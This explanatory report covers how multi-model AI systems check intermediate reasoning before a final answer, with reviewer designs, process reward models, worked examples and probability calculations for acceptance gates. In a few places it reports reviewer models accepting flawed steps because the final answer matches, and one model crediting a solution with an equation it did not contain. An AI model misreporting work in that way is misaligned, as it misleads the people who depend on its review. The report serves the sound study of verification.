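# Checking intermediate reasoning in multi-model AI systems before the final answer is written

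## What a review stage does and why final answers alone are not enough

A multi-model AI system gives one question to several language models, or to the same model several times, and combines the responses into a single answer. On a hard problem, the models usually write out a chain of steps before the result, and any of those steps can be wrong. Many systems therefore add a review stage before the final answer is written, in which another model or program checks the calculations and arguments and looks for anything missing.

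Papers use different names for the parts of these systems. In this report, a *solver* is a model, or a single call to a model, that produces a full or partial solution. A *partial solution* is any intermediate product, such as a step, a lemma (a small result on the way to a bigger one), the result of a subtask or a draft answer. A *reviewer* is a model or program that judges a solver's work before the system writes its final answer; many papers call it a verifier, critic or judge. The *gate* is the rule that turns the reviewers' verdicts into a decision to accept, repair or discard a partial solution. The *synthesiser* writes the final answer from the partial solutions that the gate does not discard.

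In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology*, Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues (2026) built panels of four different models. Each model diagnosed a written eye case alone, then received all four diagnoses, including its own, with the names removed, and wrote a critique and a ranking. A chair model read the case, the diagnoses and the critiques, and wrote the final answer. Because this design has no strict gate, the chair receives every diagnosis, good or bad. Much therefore depends on *uptake*, meaning whether a correct criticism changes the work that the system carries forward.

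Other designs filter earlier. In *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), three different models answer a research question, and an analyst sorts their claims, conflicts and calculations into a written summary. The writer works from the question and that summary without seeing the original answers. If the analyst drops a correct detail, the writer can restore it only from its own knowledge.

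The analyst and the writer in that system are two calls to the same model, Grok 4.6. Repeated calls to one model act as separate solvers because the model picks its words partly at random, or because each call has different instructions. But these solvers share all their training, so they tend towards *correlated errors*, meaning they make mistakes on the same items more often than they would if their errors were independent. Agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is right than agreement among independent solvers would be. *Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared repeated solutions to competition mathematics problems. On 94% of the problems, two solutions with the same wrong answer were more likely to share a basic logical error than two solutions with different wrong answers.

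### One problem, three flawed solutions

Suppose a museum charges £15 a ticket and takes 20% off every ticket for groups of ten or more. A club spent exactly £120 on tickets. What is the largest number of people who could have gone?

A group of fewer than ten pays full price, and 120 ÷ 15 = 8. A group of ten or more pays £12 each, and 120 ÷ 12 = 10, which just qualifies for the discount. The answer is ten.

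Suppose three solvers try it. Solver A considers both cases but writes 15 − 3 = 11 for the discounted ticket. Since 120 is not divisible by 11, A rules out the larger group and answers eight. Solver B infers from the discount's ten-person minimum that the club must have brought exactly enough people to qualify, and answers ten. Solver C divides 120 by 15, confirms that eight people would pay full price, and answers eight without checking the discounted case.

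A majority vote on the answers gives eight, which is wrong. Only B answers correctly, but its reasoning is the worst of the three. If the bill rose to £180, B's argument would still give ten, when the right answer would be fifteen.

A reviewer of the steps has more to work with:

| Solver | Partial solution | Sound? | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | At full price, 120 ÷ 15 = 8 people | Yes | |
| A | A discounted ticket costs 15 − 3 = £11 | No | Arithmetic slip |
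| A | No group of ten or more fits the bill | No | Rests on the false price |
| B | The discount starts at ten people | Yes | |
| B | So the club brought exactly ten | No | Invalid inference |
| C | 120 ÷ 15 = 8, and eight people pay full price | Yes | |
| C | So eight is the largest possible group | No | Missing case |

A's false calculation and B's invalid inference are *critical errors* because each breaks the argument. C's fault is a *justification gap*, a step whose conclusion may be true but is not fully supported. If the discounted case had no solutions, eight would have been right. A sensible gate discards B's inference and sends A's subtraction back for repair. Once the price is corrected to £12, A's method gives ten, and the synthesiser has both cases and a sound derivation that no solver had produced.

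The reviewer instructions in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) list similar faults as grounds for failing a proof, including algebraic errors, false implications and missing cases.

Reviewers can also make mistakes, either by accepting unsound work or by rejecting sound work. Suppose this one flags A's two bad lines and C's missing case, but accepts B's inference because ten matches the reviewer's own answer. It has accepted one of the four unsound items, a *false accept rate* of 25%. If it also rejects C's first line because eight is "the wrong answer", it has rejected one of the three sound items, a *false reject rate* of 33%. The two rates cover different items, so neither means much without the other. For example, a reviewer that accepts everything has a false reject rate of 0% but a false accept rate of 100%.

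Whether passing B counts as an error also depends on how a study defines a correct solution. Passing B is the right decision if solutions are graded by their final answers, but a false accept if they are graded by their steps.

### Right answers from wrong steps

*FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls a solution like B's a flawed positive, meaning that its final answer equals the reference answer but at least one step is logically invalid. This can happen through luck or because errors cancel. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of a model that must find 15% of 80. The model multiplies 80 by 0.2 instead of 0.15, then gives the product as 12 instead of 16, and so reaches the correct answer.

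Advani set out to count such cases in three small open models: Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Each model worked alone on questions from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), HotpotQA (questions that need facts from several documents) and ARC (school science). Each ran under four conditions: a plain prompt, a prompt with reference material, an instruction to critique its own reasoning, and an instruction to verify each step. This produced 10,734 written solutions. Other language models scored each step 1 for correct, 0.5 for partly flawed and 0 for wrong, and a solution counted as flawed if its average score fell below 0.8.

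Among solutions with correct answers, 50.2% of Mistral's, 55.2% of Llama's and 69.3% of Qwen's had flawed reasoning. The highest share was 83.8%, for Qwen on HotpotQA. Instructions to self-critique or verify made the reasoning slightly worse on average. Reference material improved it, which is to be expected for the word problems because their material came from the data set's own breakdown of the solution.

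The study is decent evidence that the problem is common in small models, but its figures shouldn't be used as rates in a calculation. Because the score is an average, a solution with one wrong step in four counts as flawed (0.75), while a solution with one wrong step in six does not (0.83), even if that step is fatal. The judges agreed with one another reasonably well, but language models can agree and still be wrong. The main text and the appendix also list different judge models and sampling settings. The judge prompt in the appendix tests whether the supplied context supports a step, so a true step from the model's own knowledge might fail.

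Other studies find the same thing at quite different rates:

- Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, used human graders on grade-school problems. For the best earlier system they compared against, 14.0% of the solutions with correct answers contained a wrong step.
- Ding, Zhang and colleagues put the share at 20–40% for three open models on harder mathematics, with a language model as the judge.
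- Pham, Le and Luu (2026), in *GRACE*, asked the question the other way round, for reasoning over supplied documents. Of the solutions with at least one step that the documents did not support, 49.5% still reached the right answer. They had picked their test items for difficulty, so this is not a base rate either.
- On olympiad-level inequalities, *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy dropped by up to 65.5% once graders looked at the steps.

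Most of the solvers in these studies were small or are now old, so the rates are a poor guide to how often the strongest current models do this.

*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on current models as reviewers. The researchers took correct solutions to mathematics problems and added a flaw to each while keeping the right answer. They removed a premise, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step or replaced the argument with a circular one. Each of the nine models they tested could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems, but the models did much worse at grading the flawed solutions. GPT 5 caught 51.6% of them, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, caught 83.4%. Human volunteers caught 74.5% of an easier subset.

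Sun and colleagues attribute part of the failure to the final answer. Models often solved the problem themselves, found that the results matched, and then overlooked or excused the bad step. In one case, GPT 6 Astra credited a circular solution with an equation that was not in it. A reviewer that works this way is checking the final answer with extra effort, and it would accept Solver B's solution.

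Reviewers also need a record of the intermediate steps, which systems do not always keep. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% came with public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

### Early work, 2021 to 2023

Modern work starts with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021). They had one model write 100 solutions to each problem, trained a second model to score them, and returned the highest-scoring solution. This improved results about as much as using a solver 30 times larger. Their training labels depended only on the final answer, and they acknowledged that flawed reasoning with a lucky result would count as correct. Uesato and colleagues then compared feedback on answers with feedback on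 steps and found similar error rates on final answers. However, reducing the share of correct answers reached through wrong steps to 3.4% required either step-level feedback or a scoring model that had learned to imitate it. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used 800,000 human labels on individual steps to train a *process reward model*, which gives each step a numerical score. Here the score is the probability that the step is correct, and the product of these probabilities ranks the whole solution. Choosing among many solutions this way solved 78.2% of a sample of competition problems, more than either an answer-trained reviewer or a majority vote. People concluded that step-level review worked and that human labels were the bottleneck.

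A second line of work skipped the training and asked ordinary models to criticise. Such a reviewer is a *generative judge*, a language model that writes out its assessment before giving a verdict. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, had three copies of ChatGPT answer, read one another's solutions and revise. On grade-school problems, one copy alone scored 77%, a vote among copies 81%, and debate 85%. However, when Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked GPT-4 to review its own answers with no outside feedback, its accuracy on such problems fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two rounds. They also reran the debate method on a larger test, where debate scored 83.0% using nine responses and a plain vote among nine responses scored 88.2%. They concluded that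 models could not properly judge their own reasoning, and that earlier successes had often relied on telling the model when its answer was right.

Both conclusions have since shifted. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a way to strengthen step checking using answer labels alone. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that any learned reviewer remains opaque and open to gaming, and favors programmed checks where they are possible. *Debate or Vote* (2025) found that majority voting accounted for most of the gains attributed to debate, which supports Huang and colleagues.

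Self-review has changed the most. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* that it improved average results across newer models on every benchmark tested. The largest and most consistent gains were on logic puzzles whose answers are easy to check, where Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 75.6% to 93.6%.

It can still do damage. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open models, and on a reading-comprehension benchmark revision lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 with results. Zhang splits the effect into a recovery rate (the share of wrong answers that revision fixes) and a harm rate (the share of right answers that it spoils):

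change in accuracy = (1 − initial accuracy) × recovery rate − initial accuracy × harm rate

One model in the study started at about 80% on grade-school problems and gained 6.5 points, with a recovery rate of 48.1% and a harm rate of 4.2%. Had it started at 95%, the same rates would have lowered its score by about 1.6 points, because it would have had far more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to fix.

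## How reviewers check calculations, arguments and completeness

Self-review tends to go wrong when a model can check its work only against its own judgment. Most review systems therefore give the reviewer something more reliable to check against, such as a program to run, rules for reading an argument, a list of the problem's conditions or several attempts to compare. Their usefulness depends on the type of error. For example, running code will catch an arithmetic error but won't reveal a missing case.

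### Calculations

The most direct way to check a calculation is to run it as code. In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe a solver that had to count the ways of choosing three things from 34 and wrote 5,884. A generative judge that only read the solution repeated this figure and accepted the solution, while a reviewer that could run Python got the correct figure, 5,984, and rejected it. They attribute the judge's mistake to language models learning mostly from correct solutions, which makes them easily misled by plausible wrong ones.

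Running code shows only that a particular program gives a particular output. In the museum problem, it would confirm that ten tickets at £12 cost £120, but it would not check Solver B's inference that the club must have brought exactly ten people.

Code can also test only a limited number of cases. *STAR-PólyaMath* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tried to find the largest constant for which an inequality holds for every shape of a certain kind on a square grid. The solver conjectured 3/4, and its code found no exception among all hole-free shapes of up to ten squares. The conjecture was false because larger shapes lower the constant to 1/2. The system changed its approach only after repeatedly failing to prove the 3/4 bound.

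The solver in that system labels each claim by whether code was run to support it. For claims with code, the reviewer reads the script and checks that the reported output is consistent with it, but doesn't repeat long runs. It reviews nearly all the other claims as pieces of proof. The solver ran code for 43.0% of claims on AIME 2025, a school contest with whole-number answers, and 14.1% on the Putnam, a university contest that asks for proofs.

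A reviewer can also substitute the answer back into the problem. Xu, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, give a case where this matters. Take the equation

(1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0

and ask whether some real x is never a solution, whatever the value of a. Solving for a gives a fraction whose denominator, x⁴ − 3x² − 4, is zero when x is 2 or −2. The solver took this to mean that no value of a works for either number, and it gave both as answers. Substitution shows the mistake. With x = 2, the left side comes to 16 for every a, so 2 is never a solution. With x = −2, it comes to 0 for every a, so −2 is always a solution. A general-purpose reviewer passed the wrong answer. In a second system, a Python check caught the same mistake and the solver corrected it on the next attempt.

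Substituting an answer back into a problem shows that it meets the conditions, but not that it is the only or the largest answer that does. The wrong answer to the museum problem passes this test, because eight people at £15 each spend £120.

Formal proof checkers give the strongest guarantee of correctness. Lean, the best known, checks proofs written in a formal language, where every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) say that a proof is irrefutably sound if it passes Lean, but that formal proofs are long and most mathematicians can't easily read them.

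A person or model also has to translate the question into Lean, and Lean can't check whether the translation is correct. Suppose a model formalises the museum's discount as applying to groups of *more than* ten. Under that rule, eight is the largest possible group, so Lean would accept a proof of that answer.

### Arguments

Most reviewers of arguments are language models with instructions. Huang and Yang published theirs in full, together with the loop around them. They ran the loop separately with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5, and in each run the same model was both solver and reviewer. It works like this:

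1. The solver writes a solution. Its instructions put rigour ahead of the final answer and tell it to present proven partial results if it can't finish.
2. The solver reads its work again and tries to improve it. This is partly a way to get more thinking time, since Gemini 2.5 Pro has a cap on its reasoning per call and nearly always hit it on the first attempt.
3. The reviewer checks the solution and lists its faults.
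4. Optionally, another call goes through the list and deletes complaints that are mistaken.
5. The solver revises the solution in light of the list, and the loop returns to step 3.
6. The system accepts the solution or gives up on it.

In step 3, the reviewer may pass a solution only if every step is rigorously justified, so a correct answer reached by guessing fails.

Huang and Yang instruct the reviewer not to correct errors or fill gaps. They don't explain this rule, but it makes sense because a reviewer that repairs an argument while reading it may end up grading its own improved version, much as GPT 6 Astra did with Sun and colleagues' circular solution.

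The reviewer goes through the solution line by line and classifies each fault as a critical error or a justification gap. For example, it is a critical error to infer from A > B and C > D that A − C > B − D, since 5 > 4 and 3 > 1 would then give 2 > 3. When the reviewer finds a critical error, it explains the error, declares that line of reasoning invalid and skips every later step that relies on it. It must still check any parts that don't depend on the error, such as a separate case.

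If the fault is a justification gap, the reviewer explains what is missing, assumes the step's conclusion is true, and goes on to check the steps that depend on it.

Treating false and unsupported steps differently makes sense if the aim is a useful list of repairs. Once a step is false, objections to the steps that depend on it only repeat the same problem. An unsupported step may turn out to be true, so the solver will want to know about any later faults. The drawback of the skipping rule is that if the reviewer wrongly declares a critical error, everything that depends on that step goes unchecked until the next round.

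In the museum problem, the reviewer would mark Solver A's £11 ticket as a critical error and skip the conclusion that no larger group fits the bill. It would still check the full-price case, which doesn't use that price. In Solver C's work, the reviewer would record a gap at the claim that eight is the largest group, then assume the claim is true. The claim is actually false, and because unproven claims can be wrong, the gate can't treat gaps as cosmetic.

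Huang and Yang's gate rejects a solution if critical errors or major gaps persist across rounds. They concede that minor gaps are hard to define, because readers disagree about whether an argument has a gap or is just concise.

For each fault, the reviewer must quote the passage, name the class of fault and describe the problem. It also logs the whole check. The quotation helps the solver find the fault and makes the reviewer less likely to object to something the solution doesn't contain. If the solver disagrees with a complaint, its instructions encourage it to reword the passage anyway, as an author might after a referee misreads a paper. The system accepts a solution only after it passes five reviews.

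Huang and Yang did not measure the reviewer's accuracy. Their impression from long use was that it seldom missed critical errors, that passages it marked as critical errors almost always needed some revision, and that it sometimes flagged steps no mathematician would bother to justify. With the loop, each model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, whereas choosing the best of 32 attempts had scored between 21.4% and 38.1%. The loop gives the solver many extra chances as well as a reviewer, so this comparison doesn't show how much the reviewing contributed.

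### Completeness

Omissions are harder to find than errors because they leave no faulty line for a reviewer to spot. One remedy is to read the solution both forward and backward, as Zhang and colleagues' Agentic Verifier does with two reviewers.

The forward reviewer starts from the premises and asks whether each step is enough to establish the next. The backward reviewer starts from the final answer and asks what must be true for it to hold, and whether the solution has established all of it from the problem's conditions. Both work in three stages. They first list what to check, and may not judge anything yet. They then check the items one at a time, with up to three runs of Python. Finally, they review the results and answer true or false.

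The backward reading works well on the museum problem. Solver C's answer, that eight is the largest group, is right only if eight people can spend £120 and no larger group can. C's work doesn't address larger groups and never uses the discount. Solver B uses the ten-person minimum but never the £120. A careful forward reviewer could catch both faults, but the backward reading also shows what is missing. An unused condition is only a warning sign, since some problems include unnecessary facts.

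When the system chooses among many solutions, it averages the two reviewers' confidence. When it is revising a single solution, both reviewers must accept it. If either objects, another call writes suggestions for the solver.

The AgentV-RL method trains one small model, Qwen3-4B, to act as both reviewers. Zhang and colleagues first trained the model to imitate about 15,000 written reviews whose verdicts matched the known label. They then used reinforcement learning on 50,000 more examples, with a reward of 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The labels appear to come from final answers. If so, the training rewards the model for passing solutions like B's.

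To test it, they had a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, write 128 solutions to each of 500 competition problems, and the reviewer picked one for each problem. Its picks were right 79.0% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the untrained Qwen3-4B used as an ordinary judge. That 6.6-point difference is a fairer estimate of the gain than the paper's headline figure of 25.2 points, which uses as its baseline a model that gives each whole solution a single score and reached 53.8%. Most of the 6.6 points came from the two-way procedure and the training, because the reviewer still reached 77.4% without Python.

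The two directions seem to overlap a good deal, since either one alone was competitive, but using both worked best. That took about 8,300 tokens (pieces of words) per review, compared with about 2,600 for the ordinary judge.

The reviews also helped the solver correct its answers. On questions from China's 2023 university entrance exam, the solver reached 75.6% after one round of revision, compared with 64.9% when the untrained Qwen3-4B wrote the reviews.

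STAR-PólyaMath checks for missing work within each step. The solver first writes a plan, usually of six to ten steps, each with a stated goal. The reviewer then checks whether the work on a step achieves its goal and whether the reasoning is correct. Failing either check blocks the step. The reviewer checks the goal separately because a solver can write a flawless argument for something slightly different, such as one direction of a claim that needs two.

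The system's attempt at an olympiad tiling problem illustrates both questions. The task is to place rectangular tiles on a 2025 × 2025 grid so that every row and column has exactly one uncovered square, using as few tiles as possible. Early on, the solver proposed a general formula for the number of tiles. The reviewer tested it on a 3 × 3 grid, where it gave three tiles instead of the correct four, and the solver had to revise it. Later the solver stated that 2,112 tiles were enough without saying where they should go. The reviewer rejected this and required an explicit arrangement. The solver supplied one, and a script confirmed that it covered all 4,098,600 required squares.

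The reviewer can accept a step, challenge it, send the work back to an earlier step or propose a new plan. A challenge starts a debate of up to five rounds, in which the solver may defend or change its argument. A third role, the supervisor, keeps a record of all earlier attempts and decides whether to abandon the plan. An ordinary Python program carries out these decisions. It reads only the verdict headings, so a stray phrase in the reasoning can't trigger an action.

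Each claim the reviewer accepts goes into a ledger, marked as a lemma, conjecture, computation, definition or answer. The system keeps the ledger when it goes back a step or starts a new plan, so a new attempt can build on earlier results. A second list records failed approaches, which the solver is not allowed to try again. If the reviewer accepted a wrong lemma, the ledger would present it as an approved result in every later attempt.

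With GPT-5.5 in all three roles, the system scored 93.75% on Apex 2025, a set of 12 very hard problems with definite answers, while GPT-5.5 alone scored 80.21%. The difference amounts to one or two problems.

Wu and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time, using the weaker GPT-5.2. Removing the ability to go back or re-plan cut the Apex score from 52.08% to 16.67%. Stopping the solver from arguing back barely changed the Apex score but cut the Putnam score from 91.67% to 75.00%. They never removed the reviewer, so its contribution is unknown. In the main runs on Apex, 54.5% of attempts ended before the planning stage, when the reviewer approved a complete solution, so those attempts did not use the step-by-step checks.

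### Scores and written verdicts

A process reward model learns to score steps from labelled examples, and human labels are expensive. Researchers can instead estimate the labels automatically. They stop a solution after a given step, have a solver finish it many times, and label the step with the share of those attempts that reach the known correct answer.

Suppose a solver completes the museum solutions eight times from each point, with these results:

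| Solution up to this step | Continuations that reach ten | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A: at full price, eight people | 6 of 8 | 0.75 |
| A: a discounted ticket costs £11 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 |
| A: no group of ten or more fits the bill | 0 of 8 | 0 |
| B: the discount starts at ten people | 6 of 8 | 0.75 |
| B: so the club brought exactly ten | 8 of 8 | 1 |

The sharp fall after A's second line shows where the arithmetic slip is without any human help. But B's invalid inference gets a perfect label, because everything that follows it ends in the right answer. The label measures how likely that particular solver is to reach the right answer from a given position, not whether the step is valid. A sound step in a problem too hard for the solver would get a label of 0.

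The estimates are also noisy. If the true share is 75%, an estimate from eight continuations will typically be off by about 15 points. Some versions count a step as correct if any continuation succeeds. A's £11 ticket would then pass, because one continuation corrected the error.

After training, the model predicts these labels from the text alone, so it doesn't need continuations or the right answer. If the system multiplies the step scores, as Lightman and colleagues did, a solution with four steps scoring 0.98, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.90 gets 0.34, and the weak third step lowers the result as it should. But a solution with twenty steps at 0.95 each gets 0.36, which is hardly any better, although none of its steps looks suspicious. Taking the lowest score instead would give 0.40 and 0.95, which separates the two solutions properly but ignores how many doubtful steps each one has.

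If the system needs a number from a generative judge, it can use the probability that the judge gives to the word "True" when asked for its verdict. The judge can also run code during its review, and its written comments can show the solver what is wrong with a step, while a score of 0.40 only indicates that something may be wrong. However, writing a review takes longer than producing a score, and a judge's own reasoning can lead it into an error, as it did for the judge that copied 5,884. Developers can also train a judge for a particular kind of work, as DeepSeekMath-V2's developers did for mathematical proofs.

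Zhang and colleagues' experiment allows a rough comparison because every reviewer chose from the same 128 solutions. On the 500 competition problems, the best process reward model chose correctly 70.2% of the time, better than four of the five ordinary generative judges, whose results ranged from 45.2% to 72.4%. On grade-school problems, it reached 95.4% and beat even the Agentic Verifier, at 93.3%. Scoring can therefore compete with generative judging, at least among small models.

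Process reward models vary a great deal, though. EurusPRM-Stage1 did worse when it had more solutions to choose from, falling from 38.8% with 32 solutions to 33.8% with all 128. This is probably because a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that happen to score well.

Knowing the right answer does not necessarily help a judge tell whether the steps leading to it are sound. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, using four models to check for redundant steps, invalid steps, and a mixed group of faults that included missing conditions. Giving the models the answer made no significant difference in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and fault, and the effect in the twelfth was negligible.

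### Checks written before the work begins

All these reviewers decide what to check after a solution is written. In VERIMAP, the system by Xu and colleagues, a planner writes the checks in advance. It splits the task into subtasks, states what each should receive and produce, and writes tests for the results. Some tests are short Python programs that check the output's format and correctness and cover awkward inputs such as negative numbers or empty lists. Others instruct a language model to check, for example, that a summary mentions certain terms.

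For the museum problem, a planner might create one subtask for each price and require the second, which covers the discounted price, to return a whole number of at least ten or state that none exists. It might also add a test that the number of people times £12 equals £120. A solver that skipped the discounted case would then have no result to return. The planner has the whole problem, while each solver receives only its own subtask, so the tests give solvers some of the information they would otherwise lack.

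A subtask fails if any one of its tests fails. The solver then receives the error message or criticism and tries again. After three failed attempts, the planner writes a new plan, and the system allows at most five rounds of planning.

In the main experiment, GPT-4.1 was the planner, and the much cheaper GPT-4o-mini did the solving and any checking that needed a language model. The system scored 41.2% on olympiad problems. The same kind of system scored 29.0% with a general-purpose reviewer and 21.4% with no reviewer. This is good evidence that specific checks are better than a general request to look for mistakes, but weaker evidence for building the whole system, since GPT-4.1 alone scored 40.8% with the same tools.

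A stronger planner, o3, widened the gap. With it, VERIMAP scored 68.4% on the olympiad problems, compared with 58.6% for o3 alone. The advantage disappeared on questions that require searching through news articles, where nearly all the tests were written instructions rather than code. On those questions, VERIMAP scored lower than the version with the general-purpose reviewer, by 10.0 points with o3 as planner and 14.4 points with Claude Sonnet 4.

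Xu and colleagues also report that, on the olympiad problems, 55.4% of tasks ended with wrong work that the tests had passed. This appears to be a share of all tasks. If so, the tests passed about 94% of VERIMAP's wrong final answers, since it got 58.8% of the tasks wrong. The 94% figure makes the tests look more lenient than they are, because the system retries whatever fails, and the errors that survive are mostly ones the tests can't detect. Still, passing the tests is only weak evidence that an answer from such a system is correct.

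Strict checks also reject correct work. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the tests did so in 18.57% of tasks, compared with 0.68% for the general-purpose reviewer. A planner can write a faulty test, and here a single one is enough to block a subtask.

When a component's work fails a test, the fault may lie outside that component. *Meta-Agent* (Xu and Tai, 2026) chooses the repair based on where the fault arose. If a component had good inputs but produced bad work, it tries again with the reviewer's comments. If its inputs were bad, the system first reruns the earlier component that supplied them. If the task was badly divided, the system rebuilds that part of the plan. VERIMAP always retries the failed subtask, which wastes attempts when the solver was working from a wrong number.

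### Agreement in place of a reviewer

Finally, a system can keep the steps on which several independent attempts agree, without using verdicts. The idea is that correct steps tend to recur across attempts, while each mistake tends to appear in only one. CRAFT, the system by Ling and colleagues, applies this idea to the reasoning, as majority voting does to final answers.

In CRAFT, one model solves the problem five times. CRAFT finds the terms that recur across the five solutions, measures how many of them each step contains, and deletes the steps that fall more than one standard deviation below the average. A language model then turns each solution into a graph that shows which steps rely on which, and CRAFT merges the five graphs.

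Every link between two steps has a weight between 0 and 1, which combines the model's confidence in the link with the overlap in wording between the steps. CRAFT adds up a link's weights across the solutions that contain it, divides by five, and drops the link if the result is below 0.3. A link that appears in only one solution can reach 0.2 at most, so it is always dropped. A link with a weight of 0.8 in each of two solutions reaches 0.32 and is kept. CRAFT then orders the remaining steps so that each comes after the steps it relies on, and the model writes a new solution from them.

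CRAFT had the best accuracy in seven of the eight combinations of two small models and four benchmarks. Its largest lead was on ProofWriter, a set of logic puzzles, where it scored 86.6% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The next best method, in which the model criticises and revises its own work, scored 68.6%. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the same model scored 73.4% with CRAFT, 65.8% with self-revision and 63.8% with a majority vote.

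Much of the benefit seems to come from breaking a solution into linked steps and writing it out again, and agreement between attempts may not be the main reason for it. In a separate test on OlympiadBench with the same model, the full system scored 75.6%, and a version that used only one attempt scored 73.8%. Across all eight combinations, using one attempt never lowered the score by more than 6.1 points, and in one case it raised the score slightly.

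Agreement also fails when attempts share a mistake. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that on hard problems it can then strengthen the error. Two of the three museum solvers concluded that eight was the largest group, and only Solver A tried to work out a discounted price. A system that kept only what most solvers agreed on would keep the wrong answer and could discard Solver A's work, which leads to ten once its subtraction is corrected.

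## What probability theory says about acceptance rules

How far a system can trust accepted work depends on three numbers: the chance that a solution is correct before review, the false accept rate and the false reject rate. Call them p, a and b. A solution is correct and passes with probability p(1 − b), and it is wrong and passes with probability (1 − p)a. So:

share of accepted work that is correct = p(1 − b) / [p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a]

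Suppose a solver is right 40% of the time, and a reviewer accepts 80% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 100 solutions, 40 are right, and the reviewer accepts 32 of them. The other 60 are wrong, and the reviewer accepts 18 of them. The reviewer accepts 50 solutions in total, and 64% of those are right.

Acceptance by the reviewer multiplies the odds that a solution is right by (1 − b)/a, which here is 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. If a reviewer accepts right and wrong solutions equally often, the ratio is 1 and acceptance leaves the odds unchanged. In this example, the false accept rate matters more than the false reject rate. Halving false accepts to 15% would raise the probability that an accepted solution is right from 64% to 78%, while eliminating false rejects would raise it only to 69%.

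### Adding a second reviewer

If the gate requires two such reviewers to accept, and their errors are independent, it accepts 9% of wrong solutions (0.3 × 0.3) and 64% of right ones (0.8 × 0.8). About 83% of accepted work is then correct. But the gate also rejects 36% of correct solutions, compared with 20% with one reviewer.

Reviewers are independent here if, once we know whether a solution is right or wrong, one reviewer's verdict does not help predict the other's. Two good reviewers will still agree most of the time, because both are usually right.

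If their errors coincide fully, the second reviewer always repeats the first one's verdict, and the figure is 64% again.

The error rates alone don't determine the overlap, but they do limit it. If two reviewers have false accept rates a₁ and a₂, the Fréchet bounds say that:

max(0, a₁ + a₂ − 1) ≤ joint false accept rate ≤ min(a₁, a₂)

The upper bound holds because any wrong solution that both reviewers accept is among those the stricter one accepts. The lower bound is above zero only when the two rates add up to more than 100%, which makes some overlap unavoidable. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives an example with error rates of 10% and 5%, where the joint rate is 0.5% if the errors are independent but can be as high as 5%.

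The two reviewers with 30% false accept rates can both accept anywhere from 0% to 30% of wrong solutions. By the same reasoning, they both accept between 60% and 80% of right solutions. In the worst case, they accept the same wrong solutions but reject different right ones. The gate then accepts 24 right solutions and 18 wrong ones out of 100, so only 57% of accepted solutions are correct, which is worse than with one reviewer.

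If the correlation between the errors, ρ, is known, the joint rate is exact:

joint false accept rate = a₁a₂ + ρ√[a₁(1 − a₁)a₂(1 − a₂)]

For the two reviewers in the example, assuming the same correlation on right and wrong solutions, this gives:

| Correlation between errors | Wrong solutions that both accept | Accepted work that is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0% | 83% |
| 0.25 | 14.3% | 76% |
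| 0.5 | 19.5% | 71% |
| 1 | 30.0% | 64% |

Independence is usually the first assumption in these calculations to fail in practice. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of open models judge the same claims and found an average correlation of about 0.25 between the two models' errors. At that level, adding a second reviewer gives about two-thirds of the improvement expected if errors were independent. The researchers also warn that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's writing.

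Shared training is one cause of correlated errors, but reviewers with nothing in common can have them too, because some mistakes are harder to spot than others. Suppose half of the wrong solutions contain an obvious mistake, which each reviewer misses 10% of the time, and half contain a subtle one, which each misses 50% of the time. Each reviewer still has a false accept rate of 30%. But both miss 1% of the obvious mistakes and 25% of the subtle ones, so the joint rate is 13% instead of the 9% that independent errors would give, even if the reviewers are different models.

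The same problem applies to repeated reviews by one model, such as the five passes that Huang and Yang require. If the example reviewer's errors were independent across five readings, about 99% of accepted work would be correct, but the gate would reject two-thirds of the correct solutions. If it made the same mistakes every time, the share of accepted work that is correct would stay at 64%. Five readings by one model probably fall somewhere in between.

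### Trying again until something passes

When a gate rejects a solution, the system can generate another. If each attempt is an independent draw with the same p, a and b, the first to pass has the same 64% chance of being right as any other attempt that passes, no matter how many were rejected before it.

Retrying makes it more likely that at least one answer passes. In the example, that chance is 50% after one attempt and 97% after five. The chance of accepting a right answer rises from 32% to 62%, but the chance of accepting a wrong one also rises, from 18% to 35%.

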